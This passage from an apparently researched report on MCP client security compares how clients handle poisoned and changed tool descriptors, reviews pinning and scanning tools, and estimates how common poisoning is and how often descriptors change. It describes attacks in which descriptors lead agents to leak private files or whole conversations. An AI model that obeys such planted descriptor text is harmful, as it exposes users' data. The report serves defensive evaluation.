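| Claude Code | No | Partly | 3 of 4 |
| Continue | No | Partly | 3 of 4 |
| Cline | Partly | Fully | 3 of 4 |
| Gemini CLI | Partly | Partly | 3 of 4 |
| Langflow | No | Barely | 1 of 4 |
| Cursor | No | Barely | 0 of 4 |

Five of the seven clients accepted every descriptor without checking its text, and none scanned descriptors systematically. Most still did fairly well, mainly because the language model refused to follow the malicious instructions. Some protection was accidental, as when Claude Code and Gemini CLI earned a "safe" rating for the deceptive link because the researchers found that neither client could produce links in a terminal.

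Cline is the only client that Huang and colleagues credit with recognising attack patterns by itself. However, its warning began "I need to address an important security concern", which sounds more like a language model's reply than the output of a fixed rule. Huang and colleagues also give Cline the top rating for displaying inputs, which is inconsistent with their observation that users have to scroll sideways to read the full values.

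Huang and colleagues conclude that choice of client matters more than choice of model. Their test doesn't establish this, because the clients ran different models. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, Cursor used several models, and Cline used Grok as well as Claude. Only Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue ran entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each stopped three attacks, though not the same three. If anything, this suggests that the model mattered more than the client.

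Cursor's result is worrying because its agent read the private files and passed them to the malicious tool while the user saw only a request to add two numbers. Invariant Labs had demonstrated nearly the same attack on Cursor seven months earlier. The test is now a year old, though, and the clients and their models have changed since.

Cline and Claude Code display tool descriptions on their configuration pages when the user sets up a server, but they show less once the agent is working, so a user who skips the descriptions at setup may never read them.

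### What happens when a descriptor changes

Clients appear to accept most changed descriptors silently. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP, states that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, likewise finds no built-in mechanism for this. According to Bhatt and colleagues, this is because clients often tie approval to a tool's name or the current session, so a new description under the old name doesn't trigger a new approval request.

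These statements describe clients in general and aren't test results for named products. Huang and colleagues didn't test changed descriptors. The best direct evidence comes from MCPSecBench, where most rug pulls on Claude Desktop, Cursor and OpenAI's interface succeeded without added defences. Far fewer should have succeeded if those products had pinned descriptors and asked users to approve changes.

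A vendor that advertises protection against rug pulls may not mean protection against changed descriptors. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), which compares the same seven clients, uses the term for hidden commands that activate after a certain number of uses. Those commands can be in the descriptor from the start, so the text never changes and a pin raises no alarm. A buyer should therefore ask which change the product detects.

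### Wrappers, scanners and gateways

Users who want pinning can add it from outside the client. The security company Trail of Bits offers a free program called mcp-context-protector, which sits between the client and a server. Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* page lists what it does:

1. It records the server's configuration, including its tools, on first use.
2. If the configuration changes, it waits for the user to approve the update by hand.
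3. It replaces terminal control codes with visible placeholders.
4. If the user switches on LlamaFirewall, a set of safety filters from Meta, it holds suspicious responses in quarantine until the user has reviewed them.

The third function makes the second more useful, because control codes can hide part of a change from the user who has to approve it.

Like any pinning tool, the program doesn't catch a descriptor that was already malicious on first use. Trail of Bits has demonstrated such a descriptor, which makes an agent send off the whole conversation when certain words appear. The company also recommends using the LlamaFirewall filter, but the usage instructions mention filtering only for responses, so users should test whether it also reads descriptors.

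The same page's FAQ describes pinning as remembering a server's certificate or fingerprint. That would expose an impostor but not a rug pull, because a malicious update comes from the same server. To detect a rug pull, a user needs to pin the configuration, as mcp-context-protector does.

Other tools work differently:

| Tool | When it checks | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| mcp-context-protector | While the client uses the server | Changes since first use, control codes and, optionally, suspicious text |
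| mcp-scan, begun by Invariant Labs | On request, or during use in its proxy mode | Signs of vulnerabilities in MCP servers |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | On request | Text patterns and, optionally, a language model's judgement |
| The gateway in InfoQ's account | At registration and after each reconnection or update | Changes to the tool list, with a person approving the important ones |

A scan on request is easy to run before installing a server, but its results soon go out of date, and a malicious server could detect the scanner. A proxy or gateway can check the descriptors that the agent will actually receive, but it is another program that has to keep running. Some gateways focus on access rather than descriptor text. EQTY Lab's mcp-guardian, for example, gives users real-time control over which servers an assistant can reach.

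No check in the table depends on a publisher's signature. This is practical while almost no server signs its descriptors, but it gives publishers little reason to start signing.

The Trail of Bits page for mcp-context-protector gives no block rate, false-positive rate or delay. Cisco's scanner did poorly in independent tests, both with and without its language model. Any of these tools is therefore worth testing in shadow mode.

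### Web pages that supply their own tools

WebMCP makes advance approval much harder. A web page can offer tools as soon as the user opens it, before any registry or administrator has had a chance to read their descriptors. Each new site also means another first use, and pinned descriptors could trigger an alert every time a familiar site updated its tools.

A browser can't review the whole web in advance, so it has to rely more on limiting what the agent does. For example, it could restrict a page's tools to that site and ask the user before making a purchase or sending a message. The browser also needs to control how pages register tools, since newer models did not stop the attacks on registration in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*.

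### How many public servers look suspicious

Estimates of the share of public servers with poisoned descriptors range from zero to more than 10%. One of the first surveys, by Hasan and colleagues in 2025, covered 1,899 open-source servers. Huang and colleagues report that it found signs of tool poisoning on 5.5% of them and general security flaws on 7.2%.

| Survey | Servers | Share with signs of tool poisoning |
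|---|---|---|
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | 11.4% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 | 5.5% |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 | Under 0.03% |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 | 0% |

Much of the variation probably comes from how strict the automated scanners were. In the last survey, the patterns were written to ignore defensive wording, such as an instruction not to treat a tool's input as a command. A looser scanner would have flagged some of those harmless descriptions.

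The zero in *Same Name, Different Server* is less certain than it looks. The census calculates that the true rate could be at most about 0.027%, using all 14,353 servers. But its poisoning check read only the tool definitions that the scanner recovered from source code, and these came from 4,238 repositories. If those repositories are the right denominator, the same formula gives

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{4238 + 1.96^2} \approx 0.09\%$$

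which is more than three times as high, though still low. The check also covered only openly suspicious text in published code. It couldn't detect a subtle request for data, or a remote server whose live descriptors differ from its repository.

Openly poisoned descriptors therefore seem to be rare in the official registry, and ordinary carelessness is much more common. In the census, an estimated 6.8% of servers are exposed to the network without proper authentication, after correction for false alarms. A server's popularity, measured by the number of stars users had given its code, had almost no correlation with its number of flaws, although the most popular tenth of servers had the fewest serious flaws.

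Poisoned descriptors are so rare that nearly all of a typical scanner's alarms would be false. The surveys can't measure how common targeted attacks are, because an attacker targeting one company doesn't need to publish in a registry.

### How often descriptors change

The number of alarms that pinning causes depends on how often honest developers edit their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents cope with changing servers, compared the first and latest versions of a set of servers. Of the original tools, 32.5% had changed and 22.1% were no longer supported. Tool descriptions also tended to get longer, so a reviewer has more to read each time.

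Registry data give a better idea of the timing, although they cover only the short public entries and not the descriptors. Bharti followed 19,099 servers for 89 days, from April to July 2026. On a typical day 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had affected a different server, the share that had changed after 30 days would have been

$$1 - (1 - 0.01465)^{30} \approx 35.8\%$$

The measured share was only 11.9%, because the same few servers kept changing. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti observed at least ten times never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. Pinning alarms would probably also come mostly from a few servers, so a user could avoid many of them by dropping the one or two servers that change most often.

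The description text alone changed on 3.3% of servers within 30 days. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most often before would catch about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Half of all description changes were on new servers with no history. Checking a description whenever its hash changes works better and needn't take long. The whole registry had 38.7 such changes a day. At 2.5 seconds each, the speed of Llama 3 in the CASCADE test, a language model could review a day's changes in under two minutes. Full tool descriptors would take longer, because they contain more text and probably change more often.

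The census found more change, partly because it counted only servers with several versions. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or addresses. That is about 21% of all 21,643 servers, close to the 19.1% that Bharti found over 89 days. The census also found that servers that changed typically did so on the day they appeared. Many of those early changes were probably corrections made before anyone had installed the server, so the census's conclusion that a user's review at installation is often out of date the same day doesn't follow.

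A tool's behaviour can also change while its descriptor and version stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From the 22nd day on, seven tools gave answers that differed from the originals, although every recorded server version was the same. These differences are not evidence of an attack, since some answers, such as weather forecasts, naturally change from day to day, but they would cause false alarms in a check on behaviour. One tool appeared to have changed only because someone had renamed a folder on the test computer.

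No vendor or operator appears to have published how much delay descriptor checks add in production. The available timings come from experiments, developers' own tests and estimates. Anthropic has published figures on the errors of Claude Code's call reviewer, but they don't cover its delay. An operator can measure this delay fairly easily by logging how long each check takes and how often a changed descriptor triggers a new review.
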